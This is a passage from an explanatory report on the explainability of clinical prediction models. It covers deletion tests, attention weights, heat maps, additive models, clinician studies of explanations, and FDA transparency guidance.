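### Deletion tests and the dispute over attention

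An explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. Deletion tests check for this by removing inputs and rerunning the model. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the predicted probability falls after removing the inputs the explanation ranks highest, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls after removing the others. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

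In the worked SHAP case, lactate ranks first. Removing it lowers the risk from 0.45 to 0.15, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. Removing age instead lowers the risk to 0.30, so sufficiency is 0.15. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which gives 0.255 here. An explanation that ranked age first would score 0.105.

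They applied this test to three networks, each trained to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) from hospital records. For comparison, they also ranked the inputs at random:

| Method | Network-task pairs where it beat the random ranking |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
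| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Integrated gradients moves every input from a reference value to the patient's value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way. GIM and DeepLIFT are also based on how the output responds to changes. A method that does worse than a random ranking of the inputs has failed badly, much like an embedding plot that looks no better than one from an untrained network.

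Fan and colleagues advise against SHAP and LIME for these models, partly because SHAP would take an estimated 300 hours to explain all 137,778 mortality predictions. That would be too slow for many audits, but it is about eight seconds per patient, which is fast enough for a doctor considering one patient.

The top row of the table is relevant to a long dispute over whether attention weights show which inputs matter. A weight alone doesn't determine an input's effect, because the network multiplies it by another number. If a network gives 90% of its attention to a nursing note that contributes the value 0.1, and 10% to a lactate result that contributes the value 5, the products are 0.09 and 0.5, so the lactate matters more. Critics also showed in 2019 that very different attention weights could often produce the same predictions. Defenders replied that the existence of alternative weights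 doesn't make the actual ones meaningless.

The deletion tests suggest that attention is useful but needs correcting. Gradient-weighted attention, which adjusts each weight by how strongly the output responds to it, beat integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and was about 15 times faster. Unadjusted attention can also do reasonably well. For one intensive-care mortality model in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), its average comprehensiveness was 0.100, compared with 0.086 for integrated gradients.

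Deletion tests, like SHAP, can create patients who could not exist, because they remove inputs. The tester also has to decide how many inputs to remove and what to replace them with. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that substantive choices like these remain open even if everyone agrees that a faithful explanation should represent the model accurately. Method rankings from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

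### When explanation methods disagree

Running two methods on the same model is an easy check, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, and no two of them had a rank correlation above 0.11. Some disagreement was to be expected, because SHAP and LIME explain individual predictions, while permutation importance shuffles one input among all the test patients and measures the loss of accuracy. Still, a paper that reported only one of the three would list important inputs that the other two would not support.

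Qureshi and colleagues found better agreement between SHAP and LIME on four health datasets, though it varied by dataset. But *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (2026) points out that two methods can produce the same ranking without establishing that the top inputs influence the prediction. In the blood pressure example above, two methods that both averaged over patients with the same known values would make the same mistake.

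### Heat maps on medical images

For an image, the usual explanation is a heat map of the areas that raised the score for a disease. The most common method, Grad-CAM, takes the network's last grid of hidden numbers, weights them by how strongly the score responds to them, and adds them up at each position. The grid is often very coarse. In Qiu's experiments, it divided an X-ray into 7 by 7 squares.

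Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study in which seven heat-map methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten conditions. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains how the study's benchmark works. Two radiologists outlined the disease on each image, and three others marked it independently. A heat map scores a hit if its hottest point lies inside the outline.

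Newer results are no better. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured hit rates of 58% and 38% for Grad-CAM on two networks, compared with 89% for radiologists. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) cites a hit rate of 41% for mammograms. Five of the 14 studies it reviewed judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

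A heat map can highlight the right area by chance. As a control, Qiu drew a box around the hottest area of each map, then moved boxes of the same size to other positions. For an enlarged heart, a control box could land on the disease every time, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. On the Stanford benchmark, two common kinds of heat map beat the controls on only two of eight findings, while three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven.

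Chapagai and colleagues also ran a randomisation test, which replaces trained weights with random ones. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. The correlation between the old and new maps was close to zero, so the maps passed. They were still not useful for catching errors. The researchers measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished correct from incorrect positive findings. For one network, the AUROC was 0.48 at the hospital that supplied the training data, no better than guessing. The network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.65. At two hospitals in Vietnam, findings with concentrated maps were somewhat more often correct, but confidence was still better at distinguishing correct findings from incorrect ones.

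A heat map can also be faithful to the model and still miss the disease. Qiu's own method, PACE, matched radiologists' boxes better than Grad-CAM on some measures. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured how the score changed, PACE was the least faithful of the three methods tested.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cuts each X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. The map of these scores is exact because it contains the numbers that the model averages. Its hit rate was 49%, compared with 38% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. So in about half the cases, the strongest evidence for the model's prediction was actually outside the disease. When a map highlights the wrong place, the map may be inaccurate or the model may be relying on the wrong evidence. Covering the highlighted area and rerunning the model helps a radiologist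 tell which.

### Models that people can read

With *MedicalPatchNet*, the explanation is part of the calculation, although each patch still goes through a neural network that nobody can read. For health records, developers can go further and use an additive model:

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that shows how one input changes the risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example, a model trained on 9,847 patients to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its age curve rises from −0.25 for people under 50 to about 0.35 for people aged 85 or over, a difference of 0.60, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.8. The curves give each input's exact contribution to one patient's risk, so no separate explanation method is necessary.

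Another curve showed a dangerous error in the model, which predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Researchers had seen the same pattern in the 1990s, when they were planning to use predictions to decide which patients to admit to hospital. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the predictions might have sent patients with asthma home.

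The 1990s team had neural networks that predicted deaths more accurately than logistic regression, but decided not to use them. Simpler rules learned from the same data had exposed the asthma problem, and the team reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. The team could have corrected for asthma, but could not know what else was wrong. For instance, pregnant women might also have received better care.

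Neither the AUROC nor an embedding plot would have revealed the problem. Patients with asthma did survive more often, so giving them a low risk improved the AUROC, and the plot would have been right to place them among the survivors. SHAP did not exist then, but it might have shown that asthma lowered the networks' predictions, if someone had checked.

In the additive model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another solution: adding an input closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which the asthma term would probably show a higher risk. So even a readable term depends on which other inputs are in the model. Whether the term is wrong also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) argued in a talk that the original model is right for health insurers, who want to know which patients will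 die under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that are readable from the start. According to Wienholt and colleagues' summary of her argument, explanations added afterwards are misleading and unreliable. One of her reasons is that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be equivalent to that model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the doctor can't tell where.

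The standard reply is that readable models predict less well. Caterson and colleagues report this as the general view and conclude that such models are not yet a viable alternative. Caruana and colleagues' AUROCs do not support it:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
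| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) likewise states that the explainable boosting machine, a later additive model, is about as accurate as random forests and boosted trees. The DeepOSSA network outperformed a Cox regression by only 0.026.

A better reply is that additive models need meaningful inputs. A curve for blood pressure is readable, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless, so the case for additive models is much stronger for health records than for scans. Rudin's logical argument is also weaker against explanations that cover only one patient, because a counterfactual checked by rerunning the model is true of that model, however complex the model is.

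A model described as interpretable may still be hard to understand. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) trained boosted trees to imitate a deep network's predictions for children in intensive care, and presented the trees as the interpretable version. In the same year, Caruana and colleagues listed boosted trees among the models that people usually can't understand. An imitation also explains the original network only to the extent that the two models' predictions agree.

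### Predicted treatments beside the risk

The asthma error came from treatment that the model did not show. In *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues (2022) propose showing doctors a patient's likely treatments alongside the predicted risk. They used records of 18,335 intensive-care stays, 80% of them for training, to build one network that predicts both death and 13 treatments, such as ventilation, transfusions and drugs to raise blood pressure.

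In one example, two men in their early eighties had just had heart bypass surgery, and both had a predicted risk of death in the lowest tenth. The network predicted that one would probably need diuretics, and that the other was much more likely to need a transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. The second man did have a more complicated stay. A doctor who saw only the two low risks might have assumed that both men needed little care.

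Loreaux and colleagues also made a t-SNE plot, but they projected the 13 predicted treatments instead of a hidden layer. One cluster had a low risk of death and a lot of predicted treatment, and clinical review showed that these patients were recovering from heart and chest surgery. The plot was easier to interpret than most because each projected value corresponded to a named treatment.

Loreaux and colleagues describe the low predicted risks as depending on the expected treatments. That is plausible, but the network doesn't calculate the risk from the treatments it predicts. It calculates both from the same patient representation through separate output steps, so the risk might stay the same if the predicted treatments changed. Some of the treatment predictions are also weak, with an AUROC of only 0.63 for ventilation. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested the display with clinicians.

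### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the doctor or reviewer wants to know:

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How far did each input move this risk from the average? | Seconds per patient for a large network; much faster for trees | Can credit inputs that the model ignores; hides interactions |
| LIME | Which inputs matter for patients very like this one? | Less than SHAP | Can change from one run to the next |
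| Counterfactual | What change to the record would alter the prediction? | A search for each patient | Sounds like treatment advice |
| Similar patients | Whom did the model treat like this patient? | Stored representations and access to old records | Neighbours may be clinically different |
| Prototypes | Which stored examples raised the score? | A specially designed model | The resemblance may mean nothing to a clinician |
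| Attention weights | Which parts of the input got the most weight? | Almost none | A large weight can multiply a tiny value |
| Heat map | Which part of the image raised the score? | Little for Grad-CAM | Can look just as plausible when the prediction is wrong |
| Additive model | What did each input contribute to the calculation? | A new model, and inputs that have a meaning | A term can reflect past treatment instead of disease |
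| Predicted treatments | What care is this patient likely to receive? | Extra outputs to train and test | The risk may not depend on the forecast |

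## Finding out what clinicians need and whether explanations help them

An explanation can be correct and still be useless to a doctor who wanted to know something else. Researchers can ask clinicians what they want to know or measure how explanations affect their decisions, and the two approaches give rather different results.

### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. In the intensive-care scenario, an alarm warns of an imminent cardiac arrest that the doctor had not suspected.

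The clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's measurements lay behind the alarm, so that they could compare the prediction with their own judgment. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was, partly because they already faced too many alarms, and suggested reporting only predictions with very high certainty. Those in intensive care also wanted to see what had changed in the patient. The clinicians wanted explanations to lead to action, such as ordering a test. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if the doctor would do the same thing at any age, even if age strongly affects the prediction.

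The clinicians considered published accuracy figures when deciding whether to try a tool, but whether they kept using it depended on how often it was right about their own patients. Meeting that need requires local validation, which no explanation method can provide.

The interviews also covered showing the doctor similar patients, which is the nearest thing to an embedding plot. The clinicians thought this could help with a difficult diagnosis but had little appeal when time was short. They also warned that patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways, which is the problem with Ruan and colleagues' assumption that patients who died are alike.

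These were ten people at one hospital, whom the researchers approached because they already knew something about machine learning. Two studies from 2026 asked larger groups about actual explanations, and both compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules. A rule lists conditions, such as "lactate above 1.4 and heart rate above 92", under which the prediction stays the same almost regardless of the patient's other values.

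Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart specialists and nurses about a model that predicts worsening heart failure from seven laboratory values. Twelve of them ranked SHAP first. They asked for marked normal ranges and for trends as well as single values. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to phone the patient.

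Some of the praise is worrying. Nine of the 15 responded favourably when asked what they could learn from SHAP about the prediction's accuracy, but SHAP divides up a wrong prediction in the same way as a right one. Six thought the counterfactuals could help them work out treatment steps, which is the misreading Caterson and colleagues warn about.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Participants rated how much they agreed, from −2 to 2, that each type of explanation had increased their trust. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Thirty participants preferred to see only the few most important inputs, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together.

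All five cases in the study were high-risk predictions, and an expert had confirmed that the patients looked high-risk. There was no bad prediction to reject, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

Other recent work mostly repeats the wish for information that clinicians can act on. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* argues that, besides detecting high risk, clinicians need to know which factors contributed to it, which of those factors can change, and which interventions are likely to help. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, by contrast, a nurse practitioner working with cancer patients expected only a number from the model and saw interpreting it as the clinician's job.

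None of these studies asked about embedding plots. The plots can still be compared with the requests:

| What clinicians want to know | What an embedding plot offers | A more direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drove this prediction? | At most, which inputs vary across the map | A feature attribution, after a deletion test |
| How certain is it? | A hint, if the dot lies among mixed outcomes | A range around the predicted risk |
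| Does it work for patients like mine? | Nothing about accuracy in a new hospital | Accuracy measured in those patients |
| What has changed? | A path of dots, if the developer plots several times | The trend in the risk and in the measurements |
| What should I do next? | Nothing | Evidence that treating a particular factor helps |

Models should routinely report a range around each patient's estimated risk. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* notes that most models give only a single figure for each patient, and that many were developed on datasets too small for that figure to be stable.

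### Transparency as a relation between model and user

Lipton's levels of transparency describe the model, although simulatability already depends on what a person can work through. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) goes further and defines transparency as a relationship between a model and a particular user, so asking whether a model is transparent also requires saying to whom. An embedding plot could make a model more transparent to an engineer who spots a scanner effect on it, but no more transparent to a radiologist.

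If this is right, developers can't establish transparency without involving users. Chen and colleagues checked how often they did, in 68 papers on transparent models for medical images published from 2012 to 2021:

| What the paper did | Papers out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Had both clinicians and engineers as authors | 33 |
| Said who the users would be | 30 |
| Tested the explanation with those users | 3 |
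| Studied users' needs before building the model | 0 |

A clinician co-author helps somewhat, but someone who has spent a year on the project is a poor substitute for a doctor seeing the figure for the first time on a busy ward.

Chen and colleagues propose four levels of evidence for a choice of explanation. At level 0, the developers have not investigated the users. Level 1 is a single round of research, such as a survey, with no chance for users to correct the developers' conclusions. Level 2 relies on public evidence such as clinical guidelines, and level 3 on repeated rounds of feedback. A t-SNE plot that nobody discussed with a clinician before publication is at level 0, even if the developers chose the perplexity carefully.

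Defining transparency only as a relationship between user and model leaves a gap, because users can feel that they understand a model when the explanation is false. Chen and colleagues do include technical correctness among the things to report. A claim of transparency therefore needs to be tested for both whether the explanation matches the model and whether the intended user understands it. Most papers that rely on embedding plots include neither test.

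### Clinicians and patient maps

Very few researchers have asked clinicians to judge a map of patients. Only one neurologist evaluated Nauta and colleagues' tool, though that evaluation did include looking at a network's hidden layers.

In *Identification, explanation and clinical evaluation of hospital patient subtypes*, Werner, Clark and colleagues (2023) used UMAP to map 95,825 admissions to a hospital in Bristol by six measurements from the first day: temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness. The study had no prediction model and so no hidden layer to plot. A clustering algorithm then found five groups on the map.

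Two clinicians on the team looked up the records of ten randomly chosen patients from each cluster and described what the patients had in common. Separately, the researchers fitted decision trees to find out which measurements determined the clusters. Both approaches showed that cluster 0 contained patients with reduced consciousness and that the other four clusters differed mainly in oxygen saturation.

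The cluster averages make that agreement less impressive. Three clusters had average saturations of 100%, 99% and 98%, with almost no variation within each. The fourth contained nearly all the other patients and averaged 95.5%. Few doctors would regard patients at 98% and 99% as different types. Hospitals record saturation in whole numbers, and the researchers had applied a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 100%. On that scale, 98% and 99% are 0.70 apart, compared with 0.23 for 95% and 96%. The map probably split patients by single saturation values because the transformation had spread those values out.

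The clinicians' part of the study shows that a small sample of patients can misrepresent a cluster. In the most dangerous cluster, distinguished by reduced consciousness, 21% of patients died, but only one of the ten patients sampled from it had died. At a true rate of 21%, a sample of ten will include at most one death about 35% of the time. The clinicians thought that a different cluster, with a true mortality of 4%, had the highest death rate. In four of the five clusters, they also found patients who did not fit, and they later said that the choice of sample patients had strongly influenced their descriptions.

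So the clinicians had correctly described what separated the clusters, but this did not make the clusters clinically useful. They had judged patient records, not the map. Neither this study nor the one by Nauta and colleagues measured whether a map improves a doctor's decisions.

### What explanations do to decisions

Experiments on other kinds of explanation measure three things that people often confuse. *Trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Agreement*, or reliance, is how closely clinicians' answers follow the model's. *Accuracy* is how often clinicians are right, or how close their answers are to the correct ones. If the model is wrong, an explanation can raise trust and agreement but lower accuracy.

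The largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested that situation with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

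Each participant first diagnosed two patients without help. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy without help was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Change with predictions alone | Change with predictions and explanations |
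|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The problem was visible in the explanations. According to the University of Michigan, where most of the team worked, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who paid attention to the highlighting had good reason to ignore the prediction.

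Jabbour and colleagues estimate that explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even the top of that range is well short of the full loss.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured all three outcomes in the same people. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and in the third also saw an explanation that compared parts of the image with stored examples.

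To measure reliance, the researchers used the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A sonographer who first says 200 days, sees a model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has a weight of 13/20, or 0.65. The researchers also counted *appropriate reliance*, which means following the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's, and not following it when its estimate was further away.

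| Measure | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate produced most of the improvement. The only statistically significant change that came with the explanation was a small rise in confidence. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the participants would have been more accurate if they had always copied its estimate.

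Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Those who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who they would be.

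Ten participants are too few to rule out a useful effect. The statistical tests also compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which usually makes a real change harder to detect. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so they may have been more willing than usual to accept advice.

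For the wider picture, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They list 33 methods, and embedding plots are not among them. These are their counts for studies that measured an outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
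| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence rose | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians found it useful for their work | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians were safer from the model's errors | 6 | 2 |

The row on decisions is easy to misread because some of the studies compared an explained model with no model. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The evidence is also of poor quality. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

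One of those eight tested a model with heat maps during real shifts in an emergency department. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancer, and more detailed explanations made their diagnoses less accurate.

The bottom row of the table matters most for patients and has the least evidence. In one of the studies with a bad result, clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong predictions that the researchers had deliberately selected. The two studies with good results used designs meant to counter over-reliance, such as presenting contrasting explanations.

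There is some evidence that explanations can help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, in which clinicians who were given explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes, consistent with the larger experiments, that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad.

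Raising clinicians' trust is therefore a bad goal for explanations. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. Even if explanations always raised trust, a hospital would want that only for trustworthy models.

### The dispute over whether explanation is needed

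Results like these have led some researchers to argue that medicine should stop demanding explanations. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, quoted by Nicolson and colleagues, call for rigorous validation inside and outside the hospital that developed the model, as "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability". Chen and colleagues describe a similar position, that developers should test models as rigorously as drugs or devices and that this may be enough.

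The best argument for putting validation ahead of explanation is that validation measures what patients care about. If a model predicts accurately at ten hospitals, and patients do better when doctors use it, those results hold even if the account of how it works is wrong. A convincing explanation makes matters worse when the model fails those tests. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, make the related point that a persuasive explanation may still give little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

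Defenders of explanation reply that validation concerns groups of past patients, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient now. Haas and colleagues describe explanations as a plausibility check on individual predictions that can help a clinician notice an error and decide when to overrule the model. For example, if a high predicted risk rests almost entirely on another patient's lactate result, a list of the main inputs gives the doctor a chance to notice. The doctor is also responsible for the decision and has to justify it to patients and colleagues. The clinicians in Toronto saw helping with this justification as the main purpose of explainability.

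Their best example is the pneumonia model that predicted a low risk for patients with asthma. Researchers found this fault by reading the model, before any trial of admission decisions. Such a trial might also have exposed it, but some of those patients would have been sent home. Testing on more records would probably have missed it.

However, the researchers who found the asthma problem had time to examine a whole model. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial saw one patient at a time, and they did not recover from the model's errors even when the explanations clearly showed them. The case for explanations is therefore much stronger when auditing a model before use than when supporting decisions at the bedside. Chen and colleagues rightly call the choice between validation and transparency artificial, since developers can provide both. But validation is more urgent, because a hospital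 can reasonably use a well-validated model without explanations but should not use an unvalidated one, even with explanations.

Neither side's argument gives much support to an embedding plot as an aid for doctors. A plot of test patients from the developers' own hospital adds nothing to validation because it doesn't show how the model will perform elsewhere. It also fails as a plausibility check because it doesn't identify the inputs behind a prediction, so a doctor couldn't use it to find the misfiled lactate result or justify a decision to a patient's family. The plot is better suited to the audit, where a developer can recolour it and investigate whatever looks odd.

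A developer who thinks clinicians would benefit from seeing the plot could test this with a trial like Jabbour and colleagues'. One group would see only the predicted risk, a second would also see the plot, and a third would see a list of the nearest patients instead of the plot. The trial should include some wrong predictions, and the developer should report accuracy on those separately. A fourth group could see a plot from an untrained network. If that plot raised clinicians' confidence as much as the real one did, the increase would not come from anything the model had learned.

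## Meeting what regulators and reporting standards ask for

Anyone selling a clinical prediction model has to satisfy regulators as well as clinicians, and may hope an embedding plot will count towards the transparency regulators want. Whether it does depends on what regulators mean by transparency.

Regulators use "transparency" in two senses. One is information about the product, which covers what the model is for, which data its developers used, how well it performs and where it fails. The other is an explanation of how the model reached its prediction for one patient. The distinction appears in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, principles that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote with the Canadian and British regulators. The British regulator, the MHRA, published its edition in 2024.

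The three regulators define transparency as how clearly the relevant people receive appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". Logic means how the device reached an output, and explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. Because of the words "when available", a device can be highly transparent by this definition even if nobody can explain any of its predictions. Lipton uses the term in almost the opposite way, to mean understanding the mechanism.

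The FDA and its partners say it is valuable to explain the basis of a model's output when this information is available and easily understood, but they don't recommend a particular method. A t-SNE plot would probably not count as easily understood, since even researchers often misread the distances on one.

### When software has to show the basis of its advice

The American text that comes closest to requiring an explanation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. FDA lists the guidance as final, although its recommendations are not binding. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued only three weeks earlier. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

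1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

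The first condition rules out an exemption for any model that reads X-rays or tissue slides, however well the model is explained. For a model that uses health records, the fourth condition matters, and FDA wants both kinds of transparency. The developer should describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method, the data and the validation results. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected input values.

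One of the FDA's examples fails only the fourth condition. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labelling covers its purpose, users and outputs. It fails because doctors do not get adequate information about its inputs, cannot tell whether the development and validation data were independent, and cannot find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendations. A plot of the 100,000 cases, coloured by cancer diagnosis, would not provide any of this information.

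In another example, software for patients with chronic lung disease compares a patient's daily step count with those of people of similar age, disease severity and demographics. This is more encouraging for a claim of similarity, because the comparison resembles showing a doctor similar patients and FDA accepts it as part of the basis for a recommendation. But FDA also recommends basing advice on information that the intended user can understand independently. Steps per day have an obvious meaning, which a position on a t-SNE map lacks. A list of the nearest patients, with their records, would come closer to what FDA recommends.

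Software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. The revised guidance moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing the overall approach, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. Covington adds that FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

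FDA's oversight of a prediction tool depends heavily on how the tool is used, as two of the agency's examples show. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help with planning. A tool that predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care remains a regulated device. The two tools could have the same network design, the same AUROC and equally good explanations.

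### What FDA wants to know about a device

For models that do count as devices, the main text on AI is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

FDA's draft guidance recommends that the labelling describe the model's inputs, outputs and general architecture, the data used to develop and test it, and its known limitations. It also recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, and separately for important groups of patients, hospitals and types of equipment. FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it authorises, so a reviewer can look up what a company disclosed about a particular product.

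FDA's draft includes a sample summary for an imaginary network that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". If 20% of patients have the disease, then out of every 1,000 patients the network correctly flags about 168, misses about 32 and wrongly flags about 136. The summary gives sensitivity by race, age group, hospital and recording device, and identifies the model as a convolutional neural network. It contains no embedding plot and no explanation of any individual result, so a company could follow the example closely without offering either.

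FDA also acknowledges that it may not be feasible to explain a deep network well enough for a user to fully understand why it made a recommendation, even with complete information about its weights. The agency therefore has developers evaluate whether users can find, understand and apply the information they receive. It also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control that risk.

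Explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and users more confident, but FDA cautions in the draft that poorly designed or untested ones "could also significantly mislead users". A developer who wants to show clinicians an embedding plot should therefore test it with those clinicians first.

The FDA wants performance broken down by hospital and equipment. Recolouring an internal plot by those attributes could help a developer decide which breakdowns to examine first, but the submission would still have to include the performance figures.

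### The repeal of American model cards

Another set of American rules applied to predictive tools supplied with certified health-record software, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 the software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, including who built and funded it, its intended population, risks, training data, validation and maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also includes out-of-scope uses among the attributes, and notes that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description directly or through a link.

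People often called these attributes a model card. In a letter about the plan to abolish them, the California Attorney General (2026) likened them to a nutrition label. The comparison is apt because a nutrition label describes a product but not its effect on a particular person. Similarly, a doctor cannot learn from these attributes why one patient's score is high.

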